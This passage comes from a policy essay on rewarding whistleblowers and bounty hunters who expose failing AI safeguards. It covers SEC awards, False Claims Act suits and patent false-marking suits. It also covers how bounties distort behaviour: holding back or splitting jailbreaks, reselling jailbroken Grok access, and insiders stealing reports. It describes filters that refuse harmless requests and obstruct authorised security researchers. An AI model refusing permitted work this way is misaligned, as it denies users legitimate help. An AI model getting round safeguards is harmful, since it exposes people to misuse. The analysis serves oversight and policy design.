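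The SEC's experience suggests that useless reports are a bigger burden than successful lies. Besides the two people who sent 12,000 tips, the SEC barred five claimants in fiscal 2025 for repeatedly filing frivolous award claims. These claims take up staff time, but they don't put innocent companies on trial.

### The British case against paying

In July 2014 Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. They had studied the American schemes and found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They argued that rewards benefit very few people, are costly to administer and could undermine companies' internal reporting. They also worried that people might make malicious reports, entrap colleagues or let wrongdoing continue so they could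 collect a larger reward.

The regulators were right that few people benefit, since there were only 48 awards in 2025. They could also fairly say in 2014 that evidence was missing, because the SEC scheme was only a few years old, but later work by Dey and colleagues and by Berger and Lee has weakened that point considerably.

A more serious objection for AI is that rewards can discourage internal reporting, because an operator can turn a filter back on in minutes, while an SEC case takes years. Debevoise points out that a newer Justice Department scheme pays only for misconduct the department doesn't already know about, which encourages employees to report to the department before telling their company. Retaliation law also encourages employees to report outside the company. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC, although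 the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports at listed companies.

The SEC tries to encourage internal reporting. It raises awards for people who used internal channels, and it treats someone who reports internally as having come to it on the same day if they contact it within 120 days. The SEC's report for fiscal 2021 said that more than three-quarters of the insiders it paid had raised their concerns internally first. That figure leaves out people whose companies fixed the problem after an internal report and people whose claims failed, but it doesn't fit the idea that most paid whistleblowers bypass their employers.

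An AI scheme could go further and require employees to report internally first, except when the danger is urgent or evidence is likely to be destroyed. Companies would then repair most safeguards sooner. But they would also learn who the employee was before any authority was involved, so the requirement would be reasonable only with an anonymous internal channel like the one in SB 53.

Paying whistleblowers might also weaken their moral motives. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel put hypothetical cases to more than 2,000 employees. When people found the misconduct deeply wrong, rewards made little difference or even discouraged reporting, and a small reward could be worse than none. Rewards helped more when the misconduct did not offend people much. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo used real money in a laboratory experiment and found that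 rewards increased reporting without displacing other motives. An employee who believes that a model could help someone build a weapon may not need a reward to report it, but might still need compensation for a lost career.

British policy has since moved towards payment in some areas. The competition authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. In 2024 Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office, called for paying whistleblowers. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, launched a scheme modelled partly on the American ones. It offers 15–30% of the tax recovered in cases worth at least £1.5 million. None of these changes covers safety claims, so an employee in London who knows that an AI company's monitoring is switched off may be protected from dismissal but has no comparable reward.

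## Qui tam suits over false safety claims

Under the False Claims Act, a Civil War law, an insider at a company that sells to the US government can sue as a relator for a share of any money recovered. But the Act doesn't cover most of what operators tell the public, because those statements don't affect federal money.

### From sealed complaint to payment

Willett (2026) describes the procedure in an opinion for a federal appeals court, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. The relator files the complaint under seal, so the defendant doesn't see it. The government has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to intervene, which means taking over the case. Judges can extend this period for good cause, and it often lasts much longer. In a case against Georgia Tech, the government took 19 months to intervene.

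If the government intervenes and wins, the relator receives 15–25% of the money. If it declines, the relator can pursue the case alone and receives 25–30% of anything recovered, though any settlement still needs official consent. The defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025, that penalty ranged from about $14,000 to $29,000.

Only the first relator to file gets a share. While that suit is pending, nobody except the government can bring another based on the same facts. Because the first suit is secret, a second employee could spend months preparing a case that a colleague has already filed.

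Filing first doesn't guarantee payment either. The government settled with the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root for more than $13 million, but over claims other than the relator's. The relator received no share, and a court ruled in 2026 that the company therefore didn't have to pay the relator's legal fees.

The government can also end a suit it has declined to join. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, which ran three sites in Pfizer's trial of its Covid-19 vaccine. Jackson reported breaches of the trial's rules to supervisors and then to the drug regulator, and was fired the same day. Jackson's suit alleged that the trial data were unreliable. The government first let the suit proceed, then intervened to have it dismissed, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden agencies with demands for evidence. The appeals court upheld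 the dismissal in November 2026.

This power protects companies from weak suits, but a relator who accuses an AI vendor of faking safety tests may depend on a government that chose the product and has publicly defended it.

Jackson's retaliation claim also failed. The Act protects employees who try to stop false claims against the government, and the trial court found that Jackson had not adequately alleged such an effort, or that Ventavia knew of one. An engineer who reports a broken filter purely as a safety problem could lose a retaliation claim for the same reason.

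### What the relator has to prove

A relator must show that a statement was false, that the defendant knew it was false, that the falsehood was material, and that the statement was connected to a claim for government money.

Whether a statement can count as false depends on its tense. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the City of Detroit, which had agreed to comply with federal transport rules and allegedly hadn't. The court held that promises of future compliance can't support a false-certification claim, according to a survey by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). "We monitored all use of the model last month" is a statement of fact, so it is much easier to sue over than a promise such as "We will monitor all use of the model."

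Knowledge includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed, even if someone else could reasonably have read the rules differently. Warnings are therefore valuable evidence. In one recent case, a drug company had asked a federal agency to change a pricing rule and the agency had refused. An appeals court found that this helped show the company knew its reported prices might be false.

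AI vendors will probably contest knowledge more than anything else. In *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, Fina and Suzor expect contractors to argue that a flaw emerged on its own and that nobody could have seen it inside an opaque model. This defence could work if a safeguard degraded unnoticed, but it would be far weaker if a finder had already sent the vendor a working jailbreak. A bounty report that the operator ignores could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit.

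A falsehood is material if it would tend to influence the decision to pay. If the agency knew about the problem and kept paying in full, that is strong evidence that the falsehood wasn't material. Fina and Suzor, of the law firm Miller Shah, point out that agencies knowingly accept some unreliability when they buy AI, so a vendor can argue that the agency had accepted the failure too. That argument would be much weaker if the contract made payment depend on a minimum block rate.

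### A filter that stops working

Suppose a vendor sells a federal laboratory an AI system for $300,000 a month. The contract requires a filter that blocks at least 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. On every invoice, the vendor certifies that the filter met this standard that month.

A model update then cuts the block rate to 60%. The vendor discovers the drop in its own test, and an engineer tells the manager responsible. The manager sends ten more invoices with the same certificate, and the laboratory pays them all without knowing about the failure.

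These facts meet every element of a claim under the Act. The ten certificates were false statements about the present, the vendor had the test result and the engineer's warning, and the contract tied payment to the block rate. The claim doesn't require anyone to have misused the system, because liability depends on what the government paid for.

If the system was worth only $180,000 a month without a working filter, the laboratory lost $1.2 million. Tripling that gives $3.6 million, and the ten penalties add between $140,000 and $290,000. The engineer would receive between $570,000 and $950,000 of a $3.8 million total if the government intervened, and up to $1.14 million if it didn't.

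Most defendants settle for less than triple damages. If this vendor paid double the loss and the engineer received 20%, the award would be $480,000. That is good pay for reporting something the engineer already knew, but too little if the engineer stands to lose $2 million in company shares.

A few changes to the facts would weaken the case:

- If the vendor had not tested the filter and had no reason to suspect a problem, the certificates would still be false, but the relator would have to show that certifying without a test was reckless.
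- If the vendor had told the laboratory about the drop and the laboratory had kept paying, the failure would probably not count as material.
- If the contract only said that the vendor "will maintain" the filter and the invoices said nothing about it, the relator would need to argue that asking for payment implied that the filter worked. Courts accept that argument only in some circumstances.

Even when a suit meets every legal element, a low contract price limits the damages. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. Triple damages on a $1 contract are at most $3, and a single penalty would cover very little of the legal fees.

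Now suppose the vendor sells only to the public and claims on its website that the filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests. The engineer has the same test result and email to the manager. The vendor knows the claim is false, and customers may care a great deal. But nobody has asked the government for money, so the Act doesn't apply. The engineer might still be able to tip off the SEC if the claim misled investors, or file a report under California's SB 53, which pays no reward.

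The Act can cover a purchase by a university or a state agency if federal money pays for part of it. Most states also have their own false claims laws, although some cover only Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

### False cybersecurity claims as a precedent

No False Claims Act suit over an AI safeguard had become public by early December 2026. The closest cases concern companies and universities that allegedly told government buyers their computer security was better than it was.

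The first of these suits to settle was against Cisco, which sold video surveillance software to federal and state agencies. James Glenn, who worked for a Cisco partner in Denmark, found serious flaws in the software in 2008 and sent Cisco detailed reports through its incident-reporting system. Cisco allegedly kept selling the software. Glenn sued in 2011, and Cisco settled in 2019, according to Constantine Cannon (2019), the law firm that represented him. Glenn began much as a bounty finder would, by reporting flaws in another company's product to its maker.

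Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, allegedly sold federal agencies systems with vulnerable software between 2016 and 2023. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* also alleges that the company lacked an adequate security programme and falsely said its software met recognised security standards. The relator was a former director at Illumina.

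Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought the suit. The government alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research had run no antivirus software until December 2021. The university had also given the Defense Department a security score of 98 that allegedly described a "fictitious" computing environment (quoted in the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*).

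Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) describes a similar case against Pennsylvania State University, brought by the former chief information officer of one of its laboratories.

| Defendant | Settlement | Relator's share | Time from suit to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | $8.6 million | About $1.7 million (20%) | 8 years |
| Illumina | $9.8 million | $1.9 million (19%) | Just under 2 years |
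| Georgia Tech | $875,000 | $201,250 between two people (23%) | Just over 3 years |
| Penn State | $1.25 million | $250,000 (20%) | 2 years |

All these relators had specialist knowledge of the systems, and most had worked for the defendant. An outsider could have found the flaws in Cisco's software, but hardly anyone outside Georgia Tech could have known that the score of 98 did not describe a real system.

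The settlement amounts are modest. The Georgia Tech contracts were worth more than $30 million, so the settlement was less than 3% of their value. Half of it was restitution, so the university paid twice the recognised loss, compared with about 2.3 times for Illumina.

A settlement also does not establish whether the claim was false. Georgia Tech denied the allegations throughout and argued that its research was exempt from some of the rules. The Justice Department required no corrective action from either university, so neither settlement guaranteed that any problems were fixed. While a suit is under seal, other customers may keep relying on the same claim.

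Security scores are easier to dispute in court than most statements about AI, because the Defense Department publishes the method for calculating them. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the defence contractor LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144. According to the National Law Review, LOGZONE's claimed score differed from its audited score by 280 points, on a scale from −203 to 110. AI safeguards have no comparable official score, so a relator would need a contract that defines what "working" means.

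Skipped tests also make good cases. In February 2026 two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over allegations that they had spent more than a decade skipping required tests on federally funded roads in Ohio and submitting data copied from earlier tests. An AI vendor that certified a new model with the old model's results would be doing much the same thing.

Evidence about an AI model may be harder to preserve. Fina and Suzor warn that a model can change so much before a lawsuit that the version the government paid for no longer exists. An agency could require the vendor to keep each deployed version, its filter settings and its test results for several years.

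The lack of public AI cases is weak evidence that nobody has filed one. Julie Bracker, the lawyer for the Georgia Tech and Penn State relators, said in 2025 that her firm alone had more than a dozen cybersecurity cases under seal. Agencies also began buying AI on a large scale only recently. Fina and Suzor report that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023. A suit over one of those contracts could easily still be under seal.

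### Relators who work from public data

Relators filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 980 the year before. Settlements and judgments under the Act also set a record, exceeding $6.8 billion, including more than $5.3 billion from qui tam suits (Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*).

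The government hasn't collected all of the $6.8 billion. Judgments worth more than $2.8 billion are under appeal, and six cases account for nearly 60% of the total, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Most of the total came from health care. Cybersecurity settlements came to just over $52 million, less than 1% of the total but three times the previous year's figure.

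Relators received $330 million, about 6% of the qui tam total, even though the law normally gives them at least 15%. National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026) suggests that some shares weren't final yet, or that more of the money came from claims the relators hadn't made.

Many relators are now outsiders. Since fiscal 2024, more than 45% of qui tam complaints have come from data miners, who are people or firms that search public government data for signs of fraud. A typical data miner might compare a company's application for a pandemic loan with public records of the company's size.

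On 30 April 2026 the Justice Department responded with the FOCUS initiative (Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics). The department invites data miners to meet its lawyers and explain how they validate their findings, and it promises to prioritize those who do careful work before filing. Data miners can still file without a meeting (Justice Department's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*).

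The department has reason to be selective. In its announcement, quoted in King & Spalding's *DOJ Announces New Initiative to Prioritize Working with Certain “Data Miner” Relators* (2026), it counted about 840 settlements and judgments over pandemic-relief programmes, more than three-quarters of them from cases it had started itself. The department took this to suggest that qui tam suits succeed less often. That may well be right, but establishing it would also require the number of cases that the department and relators each began. Sidley's *DOJ’s FOCUS Initiative* (2026) adds that courts have frequently dismissed data miners' suits for not describing the fraud in enough detail.

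Courts must also generally dismiss a qui tam suit if the news media, or certain federal reports or proceedings, have already disclosed substantially the same allegations. The relator can continue as an "original source", which usually requires independent knowledge that adds something material. In 2025 an appeals court rejected an original-source argument from a relator who had relied on publicly available data. The government can prevent dismissal on these grounds by opposing it, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Launches FOCUS Initiative, Seeks Data Miners* (2026) notes.

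A data miner could try something similar with AI by looking up which agencies had bought a model and rerunning old jailbreaks on the public version. The data miner's own unpublished results wouldn't count as publicly disclosed, though a news report about the same failure could block a later relator. The larger problem is that a successful jailbreak shows only that the public version failed. The agency may use different filters, and the vendor may have promised something else in the contract or not know about the failure. A data miner would probably need an insider's help to turn the finding into a case.

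### Whether qui tam is constitutional

Defendants have argued for decades that qui tam suits let private people exercise a power that the US Constitution gives to the president. In September 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Zafirov* that the qui tam provisions are unconstitutional because a relator acts as an officer of the United States without having been properly appointed. No earlier decision striking down the provisions on constitutional grounds was still in force at the time.

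On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, unanimously reversed that decision. It held that relators aren't officers because their role lasts only as long as one case. But it sent two other arguments back to the trial judge, about the president's executive power and the duty to see that the laws are carried out (Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*).

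Two more appeals raise the question. The Third Circuit heard one in March 2026, then referred it to mediation without ruling. The other is before the Fifth Circuit, which upheld qui tam in 2001, though two of its judges have recently questioned that decision. The Justice Department has joined the Fifth Circuit case to defend the law.

Three Supreme Court justices said in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against qui tam, but the court declined to take up the issue in May 2026. Relators can therefore still sue nationwide. But someone who files now may spend years on a case that a later ruling could end, and any new AI law that relies on private suits would carry the same risk.

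### Patent false marking

The United States has already tried paying anyone to sue over a false public statement. Patent law prohibited companies from marking a product as patented when it wasn't, if they meant to deceive the public. Anyone could sue, even if the government hadn't bought the product, and keep half of the fine, which was up to $500 for each offence.

For a long time few people sued, because many courts treated a whole production run as one offence, which limited the plaintiff's half of the fine to $250. In December 2009 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled in *Forest Group v. Bon Tool* that every falsely marked article was a separate offence. The eventual fine in that case, which was about stilts for construction workers, was $6,840, or $180 for each of 38 articles. The court recognised that its ruling might create an industry of plaintiffs who had suffered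 no harm, but said the law allowed it. It added that judges could set the fine at a fraction of a penny per article for cheap, mass-produced goods.

People filed hundreds of suits over the following year. One plaintiff, a patent lawyer, had sued Solo Cup over expired patent numbers on more than 21 billion plastic lids. At $500 each, the maximum fine would have exceeded $10 trillion. Solo had followed legal advice to replace its moulds as they wore out, not all at once, and the Federal Circuit ruled in June 2010 that the company had not meant to deceive anyone. Another patent lawyer sued Brooks Brothers over bow ties whose patents had expired in the 1950s. The court let that suit proceed in August 2010 because a breach of the law injured the government and Congress could let a private person sue over that injury.

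Most of the suits were about claims that had once been true. A House of Representatives committee cited a survey in which a large majority of suits concerned valid patents that had covered the product and then expired. These outdated claims were easy to find, since anyone could read the patent number on a package and look up when the patent expired, but few of them mattered to customers.

Congress ended the private suits in September 2011. Since then, only the government can seek the fine, and only injured competitors can sue for compensation. Marking a product with an expired patent that once covered it is no longer an offence. The changes also applied to pending cases, so most relators got nothing for work they had already done.

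### What a reward law for AI safety claims would need

An AI law that paid anyone to challenge a false safety claim could easily draw the same flood of suits. Old web pages and documents are full of statements about models that operators have since changed, and software could find thousands of them in an afternoon. Exempting outdated claims, as Congress did for expired patents, would avoid the flood but would also exempt claims about safeguards that have since degraded. A filter that no longer works may do more harm than an expired patent number on a lid.

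It would be better to make operators date each claim and name the model version and product it covers. If an operator says that a filter blocked 95% of test requests on a named model in March, that statement remains true after the filter weakens. But if the operator still presents the figure as current in December, a finder can test it.

The law could then treat neglect differently from deceit. Someone who showed that a current claim was out of date would receive a modest fixed payment, and the operator would have, say, 30 days to correct the claim or repair the safeguard. The person would receive a share of a larger penalty only if the operator missed the deadline or had known about the failure all along. Without the penalty for known failures, operators could leave false claims up until somebody complained.

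Penalties shouldn't multiply with the number of users or conversations. At $500 for each of 100 million users, one false sentence would cost the operator $50 billion, and lawyers would file weak cases in the hope of a settlement. Triple damages aren't a ready alternative, because the government often has no loss to triple. The penalty could instead depend on the product's revenue, how long the operator knew about the failure, and how much danger it created.

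Somebody also has to screen the cases. The False Claims Act has a sealed period for investigation and expressly lets the government dismiss a bad suit, while the patent law had neither provision. For AI, the screening body would need technical staff who could reproduce a failure, and it shouldn't be an agency that buys the operator's products. Once the danger has passed, it should also publish its reasons for dismissing a case, so that outsiders can tell whether it did so because the case was weak or because it was embarrassing.

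The constitutionally safest design would pay for information and leave the lawsuit to the government, as the SEC scheme does. But an agency could then ignore a good report. A compromise would let the finder ask a court to review a refusal to investigate, without giving the finder control of the case.

Such a law would also have to require operators to make specific claims. If only precise statements can lead to a penalty, the easiest way for an operator to avoid one is to replace the block rate on its website with a statement that it takes safety seriously.

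## How payment distorts the behaviour of finders and operators

If only precise safety claims can lead to a penalty, operators have a reason to make vague ones. Other ways of paying for failures have side effects too, even when all the reports are true and nobody colludes. Some of these effects have appeared in AI programmes, while others are inferences from software bounties, fraud law or economic models.

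| Behaviour | Evidence in AI programmes | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a flaw for a better reward | Inferred | Google's account of its browser contest |
| Splitting one flaw into many reports | Observed | Replay of a coding contest |
| Searching only for paid failures | Concentration observed, cause uncertain | Google's reward increase |
| Selling to a higher bidder | Market observed, lost bounty reports inferred | Markets for software exploits |
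| Planting a flaw for an associate | Inferred | None given here |
| Resubmitting other people's reports | Inferred | HackerOne, 2022 |
| Waiting for damages to grow | Inferred | Late tips to the SEC, motive unclear |
| Repairing only the reported example | Observed, but not after bounty payments | None given here |
| Choosing a strong target | Narrow scopes observed, motive inferred | None given here |
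| Cutting internal testing | Inferred | An economic model |
| Refusing legitimate requests to avoid payouts | Refusals observed, motive inferred | None given here |
| Displacing goodwill | Uncertain | Mixed |

### Reporting now or waiting

A finder who holds a flaw risks losing it, because another finder may report it first or a model update may happen to close it. If the reward is *R*₀ now and *R*₁ in *m* months, and *h* is the chance of losing the flaw in any month, waiting pays when

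*R*₁ × (1 − *h*)ᵐ > *R*₀

OpenAI doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. A finder who had known this three months ahead would have gained by waiting if *h* was below about 21%. Finders rarely have such notice. If they see a 30% chance of a doubling and a 70% chance of no change, a three-month wait pays only when *h* is below about 8%. *h* is lowest for the flaws that are hardest to find, so finders gain most by holding back the ones that operators are least likely to discover themselves.

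A reward that rises on a published schedule makes the problem worse. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* describes a proposed auction in which the reward climbs steadily and only the first person to report a bug gets it. Suppose the reward starts at $10,000 and rises by $2,000 a month, and *h* is 10%. A finder does best by waiting four months, until the reward reaches $18,000. Allowing for the risk of losing the flaw, waiting raises the expected payment by only about $1,800, but it leaves users exposed for four more months. If *h* were 25%, the finder should report immediately.

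Contests also tempt finders to hold back what they find. Google used to run Pwnium, a one-day competition for attacks on its Chrome software. Willis (2015), in *Pwnium V*, explained that anyone who found a good enough chain of bugs would very likely save it for the contest, which left users at risk and meant that somebody else might report it first. Google switched to year-round rewards of up to $50,000. Willis didn't count the bugs held back, but when Google asked its handful of participants, they said they wanted to be able to report all year. With year-round rewards, however, the sponsor loses the burst of attention that a deadline brings.

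Finders may also withhold work during a contest if rivals can see it. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies contests to improve code or proofs in which each successful entry becomes public. If the winner takes the whole prize, a rival can win by copying the leader's entry and adding a tiny improvement, so the leader's best defence is to submit at the last minute.

An operator can reduce what finders gain by delaying reports if it makes reward increases retroactive, as OpenAI did in November for security awards from the previous 30 days. A 90-day window would protect more finders. If the reward doubled from $25,000, each award in that window would cost the operator another $25,000.

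### Splitting one flaw into several reports

The clearest case of splitting in an AI programme comes from the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. There, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and shared $7,400 in rewards. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that the judges wanted evidence of systematic failures and offered $500 for each one, but added a $50 award for interesting single prompts to keep people motivated. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and earn $50 for each, and the judges received so many that they stopped paying for single ones at the end of the first day.

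From then on, a jailbreak earned money only if it demonstrated a general failure, which took much more work. One winner recalls in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* that the harder tier required hundreds of samples. A security engineer who had relied on single jailbreaks found the new rule frustrating but went on to win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the earlier $50 payments, so they recommend limiting small awards instead of abolishing them.

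Another remedy is to penalise duplicates. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built AI systems that found and patched software flaws. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes one of those systems, says teams lost points for submitting several patches for the same root cause. *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, says they could also gain or lose up to seven points for how they grouped related findings. Judges need to know the root cause to apply such rules, and they often don't know it for jailbreaks.

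Zanolini and Le favour a payment rule that makes splitting pointless. Applied to a jailbreak bounty with ten forbidden questions, it would set a total reward Φ(*k*) for getting *k* of them answered. A report that raised the record from *a* questions to *b* would earn

Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)

If Φ(5) is $5,000 and Φ(10) is $25,000, a finder who goes from zero to ten in one report earns $25,000. Reporting at five and again at ten earns the same total, $5,000 plus $20,000, and using a second name doesn't increase it. Prizes awarded by rank lack this protection. When the researchers replayed part of a real coding contest, they found that one entrant could have won $9,600 instead of $6,000 by using two names.

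The rule has a serious drawback for safeguards, because once someone has obtained all ten answers, a second jailbreak that exploits a different weakness earns nothing. The rule also works less well when scores vary by chance. When the researchers tested a change that only renamed a variable, a noisy check accepted it 8 times out of 20. They suggest charging a fee for each attempt, but this would deter some honest finders, as a deposit does.

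### Searching for paid failures and selling elsewhere

The shift in reports after Google raised its payments in 2024 suggests that payment steers finders towards some failures and away from others, but finders' habits matter too. Participants at DEF CON could earn money in many ways, because OLMo's documentation claimed that the model suited all common uses, yet the vast majority of their reports concerned the content filter. One policy researcher instead asked for legal advice, which the model readily gave, sometimes with invented details.

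Sponsors may therefore have to pay extra for reports on neglected claims, not just include those claims in the rules. The DEF CON organisers had $2,600 left over that could have funded this. They would also have needed judges who understood the subject, and they happened to have legal experts on hand. A company that receives reports about medicine, law and chemistry would have to hire several kinds of expert.

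A finder can also sell a flaw to someone who wants to use it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) explains that bounties usually reward responsible disclosure, while markets for attacks pay for exclusive access and stealth. A jailbreak can earn money every month until the operator blocks it. If 100 subscribers paid $50 a month for jailbroken access, the seller would match a $25,000 bounty in five months.

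Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot aimed at cybercriminals, resells jailbroken access to xAI's Grok, according to research reported by Todd in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. This doesn't show that a finder turned down a bounty for a higher offer. xAI had no jailbreak bounty when the Future of Life Institute compared companies in July 2025.

Outbidding criminals is expensive because the operator must pay the higher price to honest finders as well. It may be cheaper to detect resellers and close their accounts quickly, since a jailbreak that lasts a week is worth much less to them than one that lasts a year. But closer monitoring leaves ordinary users with less privacy.

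### Insiders who create or steal findings

An employee who controls a filter could loosen one setting, tell a friend where to look and share the bounty. This is an inference for AI programmes. The fraud could be hard to prove, because the employee could call the change an accident. The organisers at DEF CON made an honest mistake of this kind when they connected OLMo's safety filter in a more permissive way than they expected. This made jailbreaks easier, and they noticed only while processing reports.

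An operator can require a second person to approve every change to a safeguard, and can check who made the relevant change before it pays a large reward. Both checks take staff time, and the approval rule may delay urgent repairs. Very few people should know where an operator has planted faults to test its finders, because anyone who knows can be similarly tempted to sell that information.

Stealing a finding takes less skill than producing one. In April 2022 HackerOne, the platform that later hosted Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, hired an employee who could read finders' confidential reports to its customers. The employee contacted seven of those customers outside the platform under the name "rzlr" and passed off existing findings as new ones. The employee collected a handful of bounties through a fictitious account (Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug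 Reports for Personal Gain*).

Finders often discover the same flaw independently, so a duplicate report does not look suspicious. But on 22 June, one customer doubted that a duplicate was a coincidence and complained that the sender's language was intimidating. HackerOne found in its logs that a single employee had opened every report in question, and it cut off that person's access within 24 hours. Based on the dates in The Stack, the employee had had access for 80 days. The original finders lost no money.

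HackerOne responded with plans for better logs, more staff to watch for insider threats, stricter screening of new employees and tighter separation of data. However, a reviewer who sees only a few reports is worse at spotting duplicates. This case did not involve an AI safeguard, but a stolen jailbreak could be even harder to trace, since the thief could reword it before submitting it.

### Relators and growing damages

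A relator's share grows with the damages, so relators too can gain by waiting. In the earlier example, a vendor's broken filter costs a federal laboratory $120,000 a month. With triple damages and a penalty for each invoice, waiting another month adds about $75,000 to the award of a relator who receives 20%.

If the award grows by the same amount each month, a relator who has already waited *n* months gains by waiting one more when

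*h* < 1/(*n* + 1)

where *h* is now the chance that someone else files first that month. After two months, waiting pays if that chance is below 33%. After ten months the limit is 9%, so the temptation fades as the potential award grows.

The first-to-file rule makes *h* costly, and because the first suit is sealed, nobody can check whether a colleague has already filed. But the rule has little effect when only one person knows about the fraud.

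There is little evidence that relators delay for money. James Glenn sued Cisco three years after finding the flaws in its software, but had reported them to the company in the meantime. The whistleblowers whose awards the SEC reduced for delay may have been waiting for a larger one, but may equally have feared losing their jobs.

A law could cap the relator's share at its value 60 days after the relator learned of the fraud. This would remove most of the gain from waiting, but it would also penalise relators who spent the time gathering proof. Courts would also have to establish when each relator knew enough to act.

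### Narrow repairs and convenient targets

An operator can close a report by blocking the example in it and leaving similar attacks untouched. The two relevant AI cases in 2026 both involved Anthropic. Its new filter for Fable 5 targeted one reported technique, and a researcher said that a jailbreak it had marked "resolved" still worked. Both cases arose outside bounties, so payment doesn't explain narrow repairs, though a bounty that pays per report does nothing to prevent them.

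Sometimes the easiest repair is to change the claim. After the finding at DEF CON about legal advice, the organisers amended OLMo's documentation to say that the model was not for legal advice. This was a legitimate result because the contest was about the documentation, but it did not stop the model from giving such advice.

Finders have little power to make companies fix the failures they report. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers. He says that companies decide for themselves when to update a safeguard and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

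One remedy is to test repairs on variants the operator hasn't seen. An independent tester could write 20 versions of a reported jailbreak, give the operator ten and keep the rest. If the repair stops all ten known versions but only six of the hidden ones, the operator has fixed the examples it saw but not the underlying weakness. The tester's time costs money, and blocking a whole class of attacks will probably block more harmless requests too.

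Operators also choose what finders may attack. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. More than a third of the vendors had no reporting channel, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaking, three accepted reports of it. Google excluded it on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing it "may be completely infeasible".

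Google openly admits this weakness, but finders still earn money for testing stronger safeguards and nothing for testing weaker ones. The biology bounties fit this pattern, but they also cover some of the worst dangers, so nobody can infer from the scope alone that an operator deliberately chose an easy target.

An outside body could pick a few of an operator's published claims at random each quarter and make failures in them eligible for rewards. The operator would then have to pay for weaknesses it already knew about, though a cap of perhaps $20,000 per draw would limit the cost.

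### Less testing and more refusals

A bounty may lead an operator to do less testing of its own. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models this choice for a software vendor that decides when to release a product, knowing that honest finders and criminals will then race to discover its flaws. Suppose another month of testing would prevent $500,000 in expected losses but cost $400,000 in sales. The vendor should keep testing. But if a bounty leads honest finders to catch half of those flaws before criminals do, the extra month prevents only $250,000 in losses, and the vendor does better to release now.

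This theoretical result holds only under the model's conditions. Gal-Or and colleagues stress that bounties should complement internal testing, and that earlier release is practical only for a vendor that can check reports and deploy repairs quickly. Operators often can't do that with jailbreaks, so releasing earlier would be riskier for them. They could commit to a fixed set of internal tests before opening any bounty. In the example, an extra month of testing would cost the vendor a net $150,000.

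Bounties could also make models less useful. An operator pays when its model answers a forbidden request but not when it refuses a legitimate one, so the easiest way to avoid payouts is to refuse more. No one found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype filters during a two-month bounty, but the filters also refused too many harmless queries. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes filters in ChatGPT and Claude that obstruct security researchers even when they have the product owner's permission.

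Neither case shows that an operator tightened its filters to save on bounties. A $25,000 reward is small compared with the revenue lost when customers leave, so fear of misuse or of governments is a more likely motive for tightening them. Paying for reports of wrongful refusals would still balance the incentive. Gray Swan put $10,000 towards this in its 2025 contest, about 6% of the fund.

### Whether money displaces goodwill

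Some people report flaws without expecting payment, and a reward might discourage them. In Feldman and Lobel's survey of employees, a small reward could be worse than none when people found the misconduct deeply wrong. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, turned down Anthropic's challenge, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). But Pliny leads a group devoted to radical transparency and opposes restricting models in the name of safety, so payment may not have been the reason.

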